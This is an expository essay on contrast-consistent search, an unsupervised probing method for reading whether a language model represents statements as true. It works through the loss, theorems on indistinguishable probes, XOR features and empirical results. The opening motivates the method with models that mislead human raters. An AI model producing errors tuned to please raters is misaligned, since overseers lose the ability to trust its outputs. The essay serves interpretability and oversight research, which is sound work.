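# Does gradient descent steer contrast-consistent search towards truth?

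## Contrast-consistent search and what implicit bias means

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for working out from a language model's internal state whether the model represents a statement as true or false, without using labelled answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because a model's output can be a poor guide to what the model has learnt. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model tuned to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. A method that needs no labels would be most useful for questions on which people are unsure, because labels for those questions are the hardest to get. Researchers still build on CCS. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) published a software package for it in *CCS-Lib*, and *Polarity-Aware Probing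 for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses it as the starting point for new measures.

### Probes and contrast pairs

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the model stays fixed. An ordinary probe learns from examples that people have labelled true or false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses pairs of texts instead of those labels.

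Completing the question "Are cats mammals?" with "Yes" and then with "No" gives two texts, called a contrast pair. Exactly one of them is true, and the researcher can know this without knowing which. Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token. Here x⁺ is the "Yes" text, x⁻ is the "No" text, and φ(x) denotes the activations of a text x.

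The two members of a pair differ in truth, but also in their last word, "Yes" or "No". A probe that detected only the last word would give confident, opposite answers for every pair without distinguishing true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues therefore centre the two sets of activations separately, subtracting the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the mean "No" activation from each "No" activation.

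A toy case shows what this does. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is +5 whenever the text ends in "Yes" and −5 whenever it ends in "No", and another is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Separate centring sets the first coordinate to zero everywhere, because it is constant within each set. The second coordinate varies within each set and survives. If half the questions have the answer "Yes", its mean is zero and nothing changes. If 80 per cent do, its mean over the "Yes" texts is 0.6, and the values +1 and −1 become 0.4 and −1.6, which still have the right signs. (Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so the lopsided case did not arise for them.)

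Centring removes only what is constant within a set. The main critique of the method, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), therefore describes centring as only partly removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts.

### The loss

The probe turns a centred activation, written φ̃(x), into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

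Here θ holds one weight for each coordinate of the activations, b is a single extra number called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The intended reading of p(x) is the probability that x is true. Training adjusts θ and b to make a loss small. For each pair the loss has two parts:

Consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

Confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

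The CCS loss is the sum of the consistency loss and the confidence loss, averaged over all pairs. The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own it has a useless solution, a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) use a probe without a bias and point out that it can reach this solution in two ways. The weights can all be zero, or θ can be orthogonal to all the training activations. The second is easy when there are fewer training texts than coordinates. The confidence loss penalizes the 0.5 solution, but on its own it also has a useless solution, a probe that outputs 0 for everything.

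Suppose the probe's score for "Are cats mammals? Yes" is 1.39 and its score for the "No" version is −0.85. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.3. They add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.3² = 0.09, so the pair contributes 0.10 in total. A probe that gave 0.5 and 0.5 would contribute 0.25, and one that gave 0.95 and 0.05 would contribute 0.0025.

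To answer the question, Burns and colleagues average the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

In the example, this is ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes". Applying this rule to every question gives the probe's labelling, which is its list of yes and no answers.

The original confidence loss has a quirk. It is small when one of the probabilities is near 0, but a probability near 1 does nothing to reduce it. Consider a probe that can output only one constant k. Its loss is k² + (2k − 1)², which is smallest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2, as Roger (2023), in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, noted. Nothing about truth favours 0.4 over 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this with a symmetric version:

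Symmetric confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

With it, the constants 0.4 and 0.6 do equally well. The table works out both versions for a few pairs of probabilities.

| p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Total with original confidence loss | Total with symmetric confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2, 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
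| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

### True and false are interchangeable

The first two rows of the table come from the same probe with its sign reversed. Replacing θ and b by −θ and −b turns every probability p into 1 − p, which swaps every "Yes" and "No". The symmetric loss stays the same. The original loss can differ slightly, as it does here, but only because it favours low probabilities, and the difference disappears once the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that answers every question correctly can therefore have the same loss as one that answers every question wrongly.

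For this reason, Burns and colleagues score a probe's answers both as given and with true and false swapped, then report the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. Roger observes that it uses one bit of information from the labels. It also keeps reported accuracy from falling below 50 per cent, but it helps pure guessing only slightly. On a test set of 400 questions (40 per cent of 1,000 examples), coin-flip answers would average about 52 per cent after this step.

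In principle, the bit that determines which class is true can be found without labels. If a probe tracks truth and puts two statements in opposite classes, one statement is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. The class the probe assigns to that combined claim is therefore the false one. Burns and colleagues sketched the idea in an appendix, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions of this kind to make CCS fully unsupervised. The procedure assumes that the probe already tracks truth and determines only which of its two classes is the true one.

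### Two training recipes

Most of the evidence about what CCS finds comes from two ways of running it, which differ in several respects that could affect the outcome. Both use AdamW, a variant of gradient descent. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. AdamW also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's slopes, and it can apply weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights.

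| | Burns and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Original | Symmetric |
| Scaling of the activations, after centring | One factor for the whole vector, based on its average length | Each coordinate divided by its standard deviation |
| Starting weights | Random vector of length one, with the bias as one of its coordinates | Truncated normal with standard deviation 1/√m for m weights; bias zero |
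| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.001 for the Chinchilla model, 0.01 for the T5 models |
| Weight decay | 0.01, according to Roger | None |
| Length of training | 1,000 epochs | 1,000 epochs, all data in every step |
| Runs | 10, keeping the one with the lowest loss | 50 seeds, reporting all |

Both groups begin with a probe of roughly unit length that points in a random direction, although their starting weights look different. A truncated normal is a bell curve with its tails cut off, and m weights that each have a variance of about 1/m form a vector of length close to one.

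Weight decay is a bigger difference. The sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 only as scores grow towards infinity, so once a probe gives the two members of every pair scores of opposite sign, training can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing its weights. Decay opposes that growth. Roger found that removing it made the loss on unseen questions much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. Decay also makes scaling matter, because a feature that is small in the activations needs large weights to produce confident probabilities, and decay penalises large weights. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a set of unsigned notes on the first public code, warns that normalising the variance matters a lot under even slight regularisation (any penalty on large weights). According to the notes, the scaling in the early code also differed from the paper's description, which is a reason for caution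 when comparing results across implementations.

The last row matters most for reading the experiments. Reporting one run out of ten gives the reader a single probe, without showing whether the other nine gave the same answers. Reporting all fifty runs shows how much the results depend on the seed, but includes runs that a user who kept the one with the lowest loss would have discarded. Other versions of the method change the optimiser. The enhanced version in the package by Laurito and colleagues replaces Adam, from which AdamW derives, with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent steps.

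The top-component method, which Burns and colleagues proposed alongside CCS under the name CRC-TPC, is a useful comparison for all of these. It computes the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for every question, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component), and classifies each question by whether its difference is positive or negative along that direction. It uses contrast pairs and centring but no consistency loss or trained probe, so where its results match those of CCS, the loss may be contributing little.

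### Implicit bias

Many solutions can fit the training data equally well, with the same loss. Implicit bias is the training procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the theory. Much of the interest in implicit bias comes from the observation that large neural networks could fit their training data in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data, yet gradient descent tends to find ones that work.

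The smallest example has two weights and one requirement, w₁ + w₂ = 2. The loss is the squared error (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero at every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). The slope of the loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

If training starts at (0, 0), the difference between the weights stays at 0, so training ends at (1, 1). If it starts at (3, 0), the difference stays at 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (2.8, −0.2), the second to (2.68, −0.32), and the weights settle at (2.5, −0.5). In both cases, training ends at the solution closest to the start. Vardi states this as a general result for linear models trained on squared error. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that this happens because each step is a combination of the training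 inputs, so the weights never move in a direction that the data do not cover.

The two solutions give the same outputs on the training data but can give different outputs on other inputs. For a new input whose output is w₁ − w₂, the first solution gives 0 and the second gives 3.

The solution depends on the scale of the inputs and the choice of optimiser as well as the starting point. Suppose the second input is ten times as large, so that the requirement becomes w₁ + 10w₂ = 2, and start again from (0, 0). The slope for w₂ is now ten times the slope for w₁, and gradient descent ends near (0.02, 0.198). The first input contributes 0.02 of the required 2 and the second contributes 1.98, although the first alone could have met the requirement. Adam also reaches zero loss, but it divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's own slopes, so the two weights move by equal amounts and end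 near (0.18, 0.18). The contributions are then 0.18 and 1.82.

CCS is similar, in that many probes that label the data quite differently can reach or approach the same lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probe CCS learns depends on biases of this kind, which may come from the prompt, the optimiser or the model. But the theory of implicit bias mostly concerns training with labels, where a solution generalises if it predicts new labels correctly. CCS has no labels, and its loss is not a squared error with a fixed target. Training might still favour the probe that tracks truth, perhaps because truth is easy to find in the activations. It might instead favour whichever feature accounts for most of the variation in the activations, or a probe near the random starting weights. Does gradient descent steer CCS towards truth, and if so, under what conditions?

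## Which probes reach the same loss

The more labellings reach the lowest CCS loss, the more the outcome of training depends on implicit bias. Farquhar and colleagues proved in two theorems that every possible labelling can reach the lowest loss if a probe can be any function of the text. CCS trains only linear probes, which excludes few labellings of the training questions but many more when the probe must also fit labels for new questions.

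### Two theorems about unrestricted probes

According to Theorem 1, for any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, some probe matches h on every question and has a CCS loss of exactly zero. The rule could be the list of correct answers or the result of a coin toss for each question.

The proof constructs a probe that, for each question, outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. These outputs add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so the probe's labelling is h. Filan (2024), interviewing Vikrant Varma, one of the paper's lead authors, illustrated this with a probe that treats "Are cats mammals?" as if it asked whether Tony Abbott is the prime minister of Australia. Grading "Yes" and "No" against the wrong question does not increase the loss. For 600 questions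 there are 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and the theorem gives a probe with zero loss for each.

Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. Start from any probe and choose any labelling g. Wherever the probe's own answer agrees with g, leave its outputs alone. Wherever it disagrees, replace both outputs p by 1 − p. The new probe has the labelling g and the same symmetric loss as the old one, for three reasons:

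- The sum p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) misses one by the same amount as before, in the other direction, so the consistency loss stays the same.
- The replacement only reorders the four numbers whose minimum the symmetric confidence loss uses.
- The averaged prediction p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, so the answer switches.

Reversing a probe's sign makes this swap on all questions at once, whereas Theorem 2 makes it one question at a time. (The theorem needs a small exception that the proof passes over. If p̃ is exactly 0.5, swapping leaves it at 0.5 and the answer does not change.)

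Both proofs assume that the probe can compute any function of the text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real probe may be unable to express these functions, and that training may never find them even if it can. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS must be an empirical fact about implicit bias, because the loss does not imply it. They add in a footnote that the burden of proof should fall on the other side, since nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things. That seems fair, but it leaves open how many labellings a linear probe can reach, which a short calculation can answer for small training sets.

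### Zero loss lies at infinity

Because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, a linear probe with finite weights always has some loss. If it gives the two members of a pair the scores t and −t, the loss is σ(−t)², which is about 0.07 at t = 1, 0.00004 at t = 5 and 0.000000002 at t = 10. As the weights grow along a fixed direction, the loss falls towards zero but never reaches a minimum, so probes should be compared by the direction of their weights.

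The loss on a pair approaches zero only if one probability approaches 1 and the other 0, which requires one score to grow towards +∞ and the other towards −∞. A direction achieves this for the whole training set if it puts the two members of every pair on opposite sides of the decision boundary, where the score is zero. A labelling is called reachable if some direction does this with the "Yes" text on the positive side for exactly the questions labelled "Yes".

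Reachable labellings approach the same loss only as the probe's weights grow without limit. Suppose that weights of length 1 give scores of ±1 along one direction and ±0.1 along another. At length 10, the first direction has a loss of 0.000000002, while the second still has a loss of 0.07. The second needs weights of length 100 to reach the loss that the first has at length 10. A fixed number of epochs, like weight decay, can therefore favour the first direction even though both have the same lowest possible loss.

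### Counting the reachable labellings

The n pairs made with one prompt give 2n activations. Centring makes the n "Yes" activations add up to zero, and likewise the n "No" activations, so the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions they span) is at most 2n − 2. If no other linear relation holds among them, the rank is exactly 2n − 2, and the weights θ can produce any list of 2n scores in which the "Yes" scores add up to zero and the "No" scores add up to zero.

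Any labelling that answers "Yes" to k questions and "No" to the other n − k, with at least one of each, is reachable. Each "Yes" text can be given a score of n − k if the labelling answers "Yes" and −k if it answers "No". These scores add up to k(n − k) − (n − k)k = 0. Each "No" text gets the negative of its partner's score, so those scores also add up to zero. Some θ produces exactly these scores, and it puts the members of every pair on opposite sides.

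Probes can reach every labelling except the two constant ones. To answer "Yes" to everything, a probe would have to score every "Yes" text higher than its partner, but after centring the "Yes" scores and the "No" scores have the same average. Answering "No" to everything is impossible for the same reason. That leaves 2ⁿ − 2 reachable labellings. Centring therefore excludes the probe that detects only the last word, as intended, but nothing else.

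With 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, 2n − 2 is 1,198, so there is ample room for full rank. Activations from 1,200 different texts would fall short of it only if they happened to satisfy some further exact relation. If they do not, a linear probe can reach all but two of the 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ labellings, and on small training sets the linear form of the probe offers almost no protection against Theorem 1. (With several prompts, each centred separately, each prompt adds two relations of its own.)

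More pairs change this. The averaged prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻), which happens when θ·[φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] is positive. The bias b cancels. A probe's labelling therefore depends only on which side of a plane through the origin each difference vector falls. A formula due to the information theorist Thomas Cover gives the largest number of ways in which such a plane can divide n vectors in d dimensions:

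C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

Four vectors in two dimensions allow at most 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. When there are twice as many pairs as dimensions, the formula gives exactly half of all labellings, and with more pairs the share falls quickly. For 20,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions it gives roughly 2¹⁴⁶⁰⁰ out of 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a labelling chosen by coin tosses would almost certainly not be among them.

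Cover's count is only an upper bound for CCS, because a labelling can pass the test on differences and still fail to reach zero loss. Suppose one pair has scores of 3 and 1 and another has −1 and −3. Both differences are positive, so the probe answers "Yes" twice. But zero loss would require a boundary between 1 and 3 for the first pair and between −3 and −1 for the second, and no single bias can provide both. For some combinations of pairs and dimensions, neither the rank argument nor Cover's count determines how many labellings reach zero loss. With 600 pairs in 1,024 dimensions, for example, the activations cannot have rank 1,198, and Cover's formula excludes only the constant labellings.

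### Ties that last on new questions

Most of these ties exist because the training set has few questions and the activations have many coordinates. A direction that reproduces 600 coin tosses must rely on peculiarities of those 600 questions, which carry no information about question 601. If the two scores in each new pair are positive or negative at random, independently of each other, half of the pairs will have both members on the same side of the boundary. With large weights, each of those pairs has a symmetric loss of about 1 and each of the others a loss of about 0, so the average is about 0.5, twice the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.5. Real probes of this kind might do worse, since the members of a pair share nearly all their text and may tend to fall on the same side.

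Measuring the loss on held-out questions would expose a labelling that reaches the same loss as truth only on the training pairs. To match truth on new questions as well, the probe needs a direction that also separates the members of pairs it has never seen. For that, the language model must represent some property in a regular way across questions. The property need not be truth, but it cannot be a label assigned at random to each question.

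The huge count therefore shows only that a low training loss is almost no evidence that a probe tracks truth. It doesn't show whether few or many of these probes would also have a low loss on new questions.

### Shared and contrastive features

To see which properties can produce a lasting tie, split each pair into its midpoint m and its difference d, so that the two activations are m + d/2 and m − d/2. The probe's scores are θ·m + b + θ·d/2 and θ·m + b − θ·d/2. They have opposite signs exactly when

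|θ·m + b| < ½|θ·d|.

In words, what differs between the two members must outweigh what they have in common.

A shared feature is a property that the model represents in the same way in both members of a pair, such as the length of the film review that both texts quote. It contributes only to m. A probe that depends only on a shared feature gives both members the same probability, so its symmetric loss on each pair is at least 0.2, a minimum it reaches when that probability is 0.4 or 0.6. A contrastive feature is a property whose representation changes sign between the two members. It contributes only to d, and a probe that depends on it can approach zero loss. Truth is contrastive because exactly one member of each pair is true.

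One of the paper's results seems to contradict this. Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" to both members of half the pairs and "Shed" to both members of the rest, and some of the resulting probes sorted the questions by the appended word. In the comments on their post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that this should be impossible, because a word appended to both members is a shared feature, and a probe that detects it should have a high consistency loss. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe had learnt a combination of the appended word and the answer label.

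Let ℓ be +1 for the "Yes" text and −1 for the "No" text, and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The combination is the product ℓw. For a "Banana" question, it is +1 on the "Yes" text and −1 on the "No" text. For a "Shed" question, the signs are reversed. The product changes sign within every pair, so it is contrastive, and a probe based on it outputs "Yes" for every "Banana" question and "No" for every "Shed" question. This is the probe from the proof of Theorem 1, with h equal to 1 for "Banana". The product is XOR ("exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true) with its sign reversed.

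Centring removes ℓ, which is constant within each set of texts, but not the combination ℓw, which varies within each set. Shah doubted that further normalisation could remove ℓw without breaking the method's intended use, because truth has the same form. If t is +1 when the correct answer to a question is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", then a text is true exactly when ℓt = +1. Multiplying any yes/no property of the questions by the answer label gives a contrastive feature. Whether that feature reaches the same loss as truth depends on whether a linear probe can read the product from the activations.

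### Why a model would represent the combination

A linear probe cannot compute the product from ℓ and w. Suppose its score is αℓ + βw + γ. The score would have to be positive at (ℓ, w) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the two scores in each pair add up to 2γ, which would then have to be both positive and negative. For the probe to read the product, the language model must already have encoded it in its activations.

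Shah argued that representing the XOR of two yes/no features would be useful to a model. If the activations hold the two features and their XOR along three separate directions, later layers can read any yes/no function of the two features with a single linear step. Marks thought it very unlikely that models do this for arbitrary features and ran experiments to refute the claim, but reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that Shah was right.

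Marks used Llama-2-13B, an openly available language model, and statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" together with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the plain statements and half the negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes trained with labels on 80 per cent of the texts detected almost perfectly, in the other 20 per cent, whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared. This feature has no obvious use for predicting the next word. The probes could still detect it after Marks centred the plain and negated statements separately, which made "not" undetectable to a linear probe. He found the same with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

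These experiments did not use CCS, but they bear directly on it because a statement and its negation form a contrast pair, with "not" in the role of the answer label. A probe that classifies the XOR correctly in every text puts the members of every pair on opposite sides. The probe is also accurate on texts outside the training set, so its tie with a truth probe in CCS loss should persist there. The evidence comes from one model and short, uniform texts, and the probes were trained with labels, which CCS does not use. The experiments therefore show that such directions exist but provide little evidence about whether CCS would choose them.

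It is less clear why they exist. Varma told Filan that the result is less puzzling when described as "entanglement" rather than XOR. On this description, the model reads "Banana", reads a claim that the statement is false, and starts a computation that involves both. A commenter on Marks's post similarly suggested that a model computes one feature slightly differently depending on whether another is present. Even a slight dependence is enough, as an example shows. Suppose one coordinate of the activations has the values in the second column, with half the questions ending in each word.

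| End of the text | Value | After centring | After subtracting the word's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", "Banana" | 10 | 3 | 0.25 |
| "No", "Banana" | 7 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| "Yes", "Shed" | 4 | −3 | −0.25 |
| "No", "Shed" | 2 | −2.5 | 0.25 |

Changing "No" to "Yes" adds 3 after "Banana" but 2 after "Shed". After centring, both "Banana" texts are positive and both "Shed" texts are negative, so this coordinate alone would fail the consistency test. But if another coordinate records only the appended word, as +1 or −1, the probe can subtract 2.75 times that coordinate, leaving the contrastive combination in the last column. If "Yes" had added the same amount after both words, the last column would contain only zeros. Any computation in which the effect of the label depends on the appended word produces an XOR as a by-product. Varma was unsure how many such computations to expect in a real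 model.

Two tests examined whether this happens by accident. Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B and found that linear probes could still detect the individual words, but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed the 75 per cent that a probe can reach when the model doesn't represent it. The XOR therefore seems to depend on what the model has learnt. But when a commenter passed artificial yes/no features through small networks with random weights, XORs appeared without any training if the input contained many copies of each feature. Shah expected some of these combinations to be useful to the model and others to be by-products.

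The number of lasting ties depends on how many XORs of features a model represents. If it represented the XOR of every subset of N features, there would be about 2ᴺ of them, and searching for the one that matches truth would be hopeless. Shah expected XORs to become rarer as they combine more features, with pairs common and larger groups rare. Marks was less troubled by ties such as "true according to Alice", which he thought might be few enough to handle. But other people's beliefs are strong candidates for lasting ties, because representing them should help a model predict human text. Varma pointed out in the interview that what Republicans believe about a disputed statement passes the consistency test just as well as the truth does.

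Marks conceded that Farquhar and colleagues' results show odd combinations can interfere with CCS, but he and Shah both expected most such combinations to account for little of the variation in the activations. In Marks's data, the word "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards.

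## The view that training finds truth because truth is easy to find

If most rival features account for little of the variation in the activations, training may find truth simply because nothing else is as easy to find. Burns and colleagues, who first argued for this view, expected few other features of a language model to satisfy negation consistency as truth does, and they presented evidence that truth is prominent in the activations. If both points hold, a search for a consistent direction would find truth early, and there would be few other features it could find instead.

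Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, argued in a December 2022 forum post that a model would represent truth because keeping track of it helps predict text. After several true statements, for example, the model should predict that the next one will be true as well. Keeping track of whether a review is favourable helps in the same way. Networks often represent such useful features along single directions, which a linear probe can detect.

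### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, with about nine prompts per dataset. The datasets ranged from film reviews and news topics to reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with two other methods. Calibrated zero-shot chooses between answers using the model's own output probabilities, with the threshold shifted so that both answers come up equally often. A supervised probe is trained on the correct labels and serves as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

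| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top-component method | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

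CCS beats calibrated zero-shot by four points on average, but most of that comes from T5. Without T5 the average gain is just under two points. CCS also closes only about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot and the supervised probe. (Labels also teach a supervised probe what each task counts as correct, so the rest of the gap is not all truth that CCS missed.)

The top-component method scores within about one point of CCS. Burns and colleagues treat this as support for their view, since it means that truth often lies along the direction in which the differences between pair members vary most. The result supports the claim that truth is prominent, but it weakens the other part of the case, because the consistency loss seems to add little.

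CCS also needed little data. Burns and colleagues trained it on small random samples of pairs from a single prompt, repeated this 32 times for each sample size, and tested the probes on all prompts. Sometimes a single pair was enough for good accuracy, though the results varied widely between datasets. (Centring a single pair on its own means would turn both activations into zeros and leave the probe pointing in its random starting direction. The one-pair result is therefore informative only if the means came from more texts.)

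The transfer results are harder to explain unless the probes find something like truth. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including datasets with different answer words. Accuracy was usually close to that of a probe trained on the test dataset. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on other datasets, slightly more than CCS achieved without transfer. A labelling that relied on peculiarities of the training questions, as most of those in Theorem 1 would have to, could not transfer this well. However, truth-disambiguation on each test set makes the scoring lenient, because a direction that meant "true" on one dataset and "false" on another would still appear to transfer.

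They also tried to separate truth from the answer the model was about to give. When they put absurd answers before each question, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The result is hard to interpret because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the model.

These results date from 2022 and come from models that are small and old by today's standards. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still lists CCS among the methods that have done well on a variety of datasets, but calls it unclear whether they would do as well on tasks beyond human ability. More recent successes without labels may not bear on CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, for example, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, matched training on human labels in three tasks, but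 they used a different algorithm.

### How many features resemble truth?

Burns thought that a future model would represent what a human would say as well as what the model itself believes, and that CCS might well find what a human would say instead. He argued that there would be few such candidates, because it is often useful for a model to track whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely useful to track whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt calls for it.

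If only a few distinct probes have a low loss, researchers could list them. They would find one, then search for another whose answers are uncorrelated with the first, and continue until no more turned up. Burns imagined that this would leave two to eight candidates, so one to three bits of information would pick out the right one, and he thought that even 1,024 candidates might be manageable. Researchers could tell some candidates apart by using questions that no human can answer. A probe for human opinion should give probabilities near 50 per cent on these questions, while a probe for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent.

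Farquhar and colleagues disagree that there would be few candidates. They extend the point about political groups' beliefs to those of cultures, believers in various superstitions and famous individuals, all of whom write or appear in the text that a model learns to predict.

A commenter on Burns's post gave a reason to expect far more candidates than there are groups of people. Suppose a model gave each fact its own coordinate, with +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. A probe could then use either sign for each coordinate, so d facts would allow 2ᵈ consistent labellings. The commenter thought this encoding unlikely but expected models to store facts in groups, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. Ten groups would give 1,024 combinations, and 100 groups about 10³⁰.

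The 2022 results cannot settle this disagreement because the datasets mostly contain questions on which informed people agree, so the truth, human opinion and the beliefs of most groups coincide. Burns guessed that the models of the time represented roughly what a human would call true and nothing beyond it. The replies seem to me to rule out a short list if it must include every consistent feature that a probe can read. A weaker version of the view is still possible, in which many such features exist but only a few are prominent enough for training to find.

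### One probe for all datasets, and random probes

Fabien Roger's *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* (March 2023) tested several of these claims on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, so a linear probe could read the correct answers from the activations.

He first trained a single CCS probe on all of a model's datasets together. It did about as well as separate probes for each dataset, which supports the transfer results and counts against the idea that CCS finds an unrelated trick for each task. But he also found that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75 per cent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Accuracy well above 50 per cent is therefore not by itself evidence that training found anything.

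Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent still removes four fifths of the errors. He took the success of random probes as further evidence that truth is prominent, though he doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets.

A short calculation shows how prominent truth would have to be. Suppose truth adds +s or −s to every difference vector along one direction, and the remaining variation is random and spreads evenly over all directions. Let c² be the variation due to truth divided by all the remaining variation. The average accuracy of random probes, with true and false swapped where that helps, is then

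½ + arctan(c)/π.

Random probes would average 75 per cent accuracy when c = 1, where truth accounts for half of the variation in the differences. They would average 60 per cent if truth accounted for 10 per cent of the variation, and 53 per cent if it accounted for 1 per cent. These figures are rough, because real activations do not vary evenly in all directions. Still, they suggest that truth was so prominent on the easiest datasets that almost any method would have found it.

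If CCS succeeds because truth is consistent, its probes should be consistent on new questions too. But Roger also found that the loss on unseen questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of the best constant probe. The probes often gave both members of a new pair a high probability, or both a low one. Their answers were still mostly right, because the true member usually got the higher score. Burns responded that accuracy matters more to him than the loss, and that a user can always include the questions of interest in the training data. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means giving up much of the claim that consistency identifies truth.

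### Twenty orthogonal probes

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to those of all the earlier probes. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the series. For UnifiedQA, it fell from 92 per cent with the first probe to 91 per cent with the second. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that singling out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information.

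In his reply, Burns distinguished directions from labellings. He treated 20 directions as one feature if they sorted questions into the same two groups. Commenters showed how different directions can produce the same labelling. If 20 coordinates each hold a slightly noisy copy of the same quantity, a probe that reads any one of them works well, and the 20 probes are orthogonal to one another.

The copies need not be separate, because a single feature can make 20 orthogonal probes accurate. Suppose truth adds ±6 along one direction and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One can choose 20 orthogonal probe directions that each make the same angle with the truth direction. Truth then contributes ±6/√20, or about ±1.34, to each probe's score, which is enough for each probe to be right 91 per cent of the time.

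On Roger's datasets the probes must agree on most questions. Two probes that are right 92 and 91 per cent of the time can disagree on at most 17 per cent of questions, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. But that limit does not apply to questions to which nobody knows the answer, where two probes could disagree much more often.

Roger also computed the difference between the mean activations of true and false texts, then removed that one direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 per cent. Burns took this to suggest that there is only one truth-like feature, in terms of the answers it gives.

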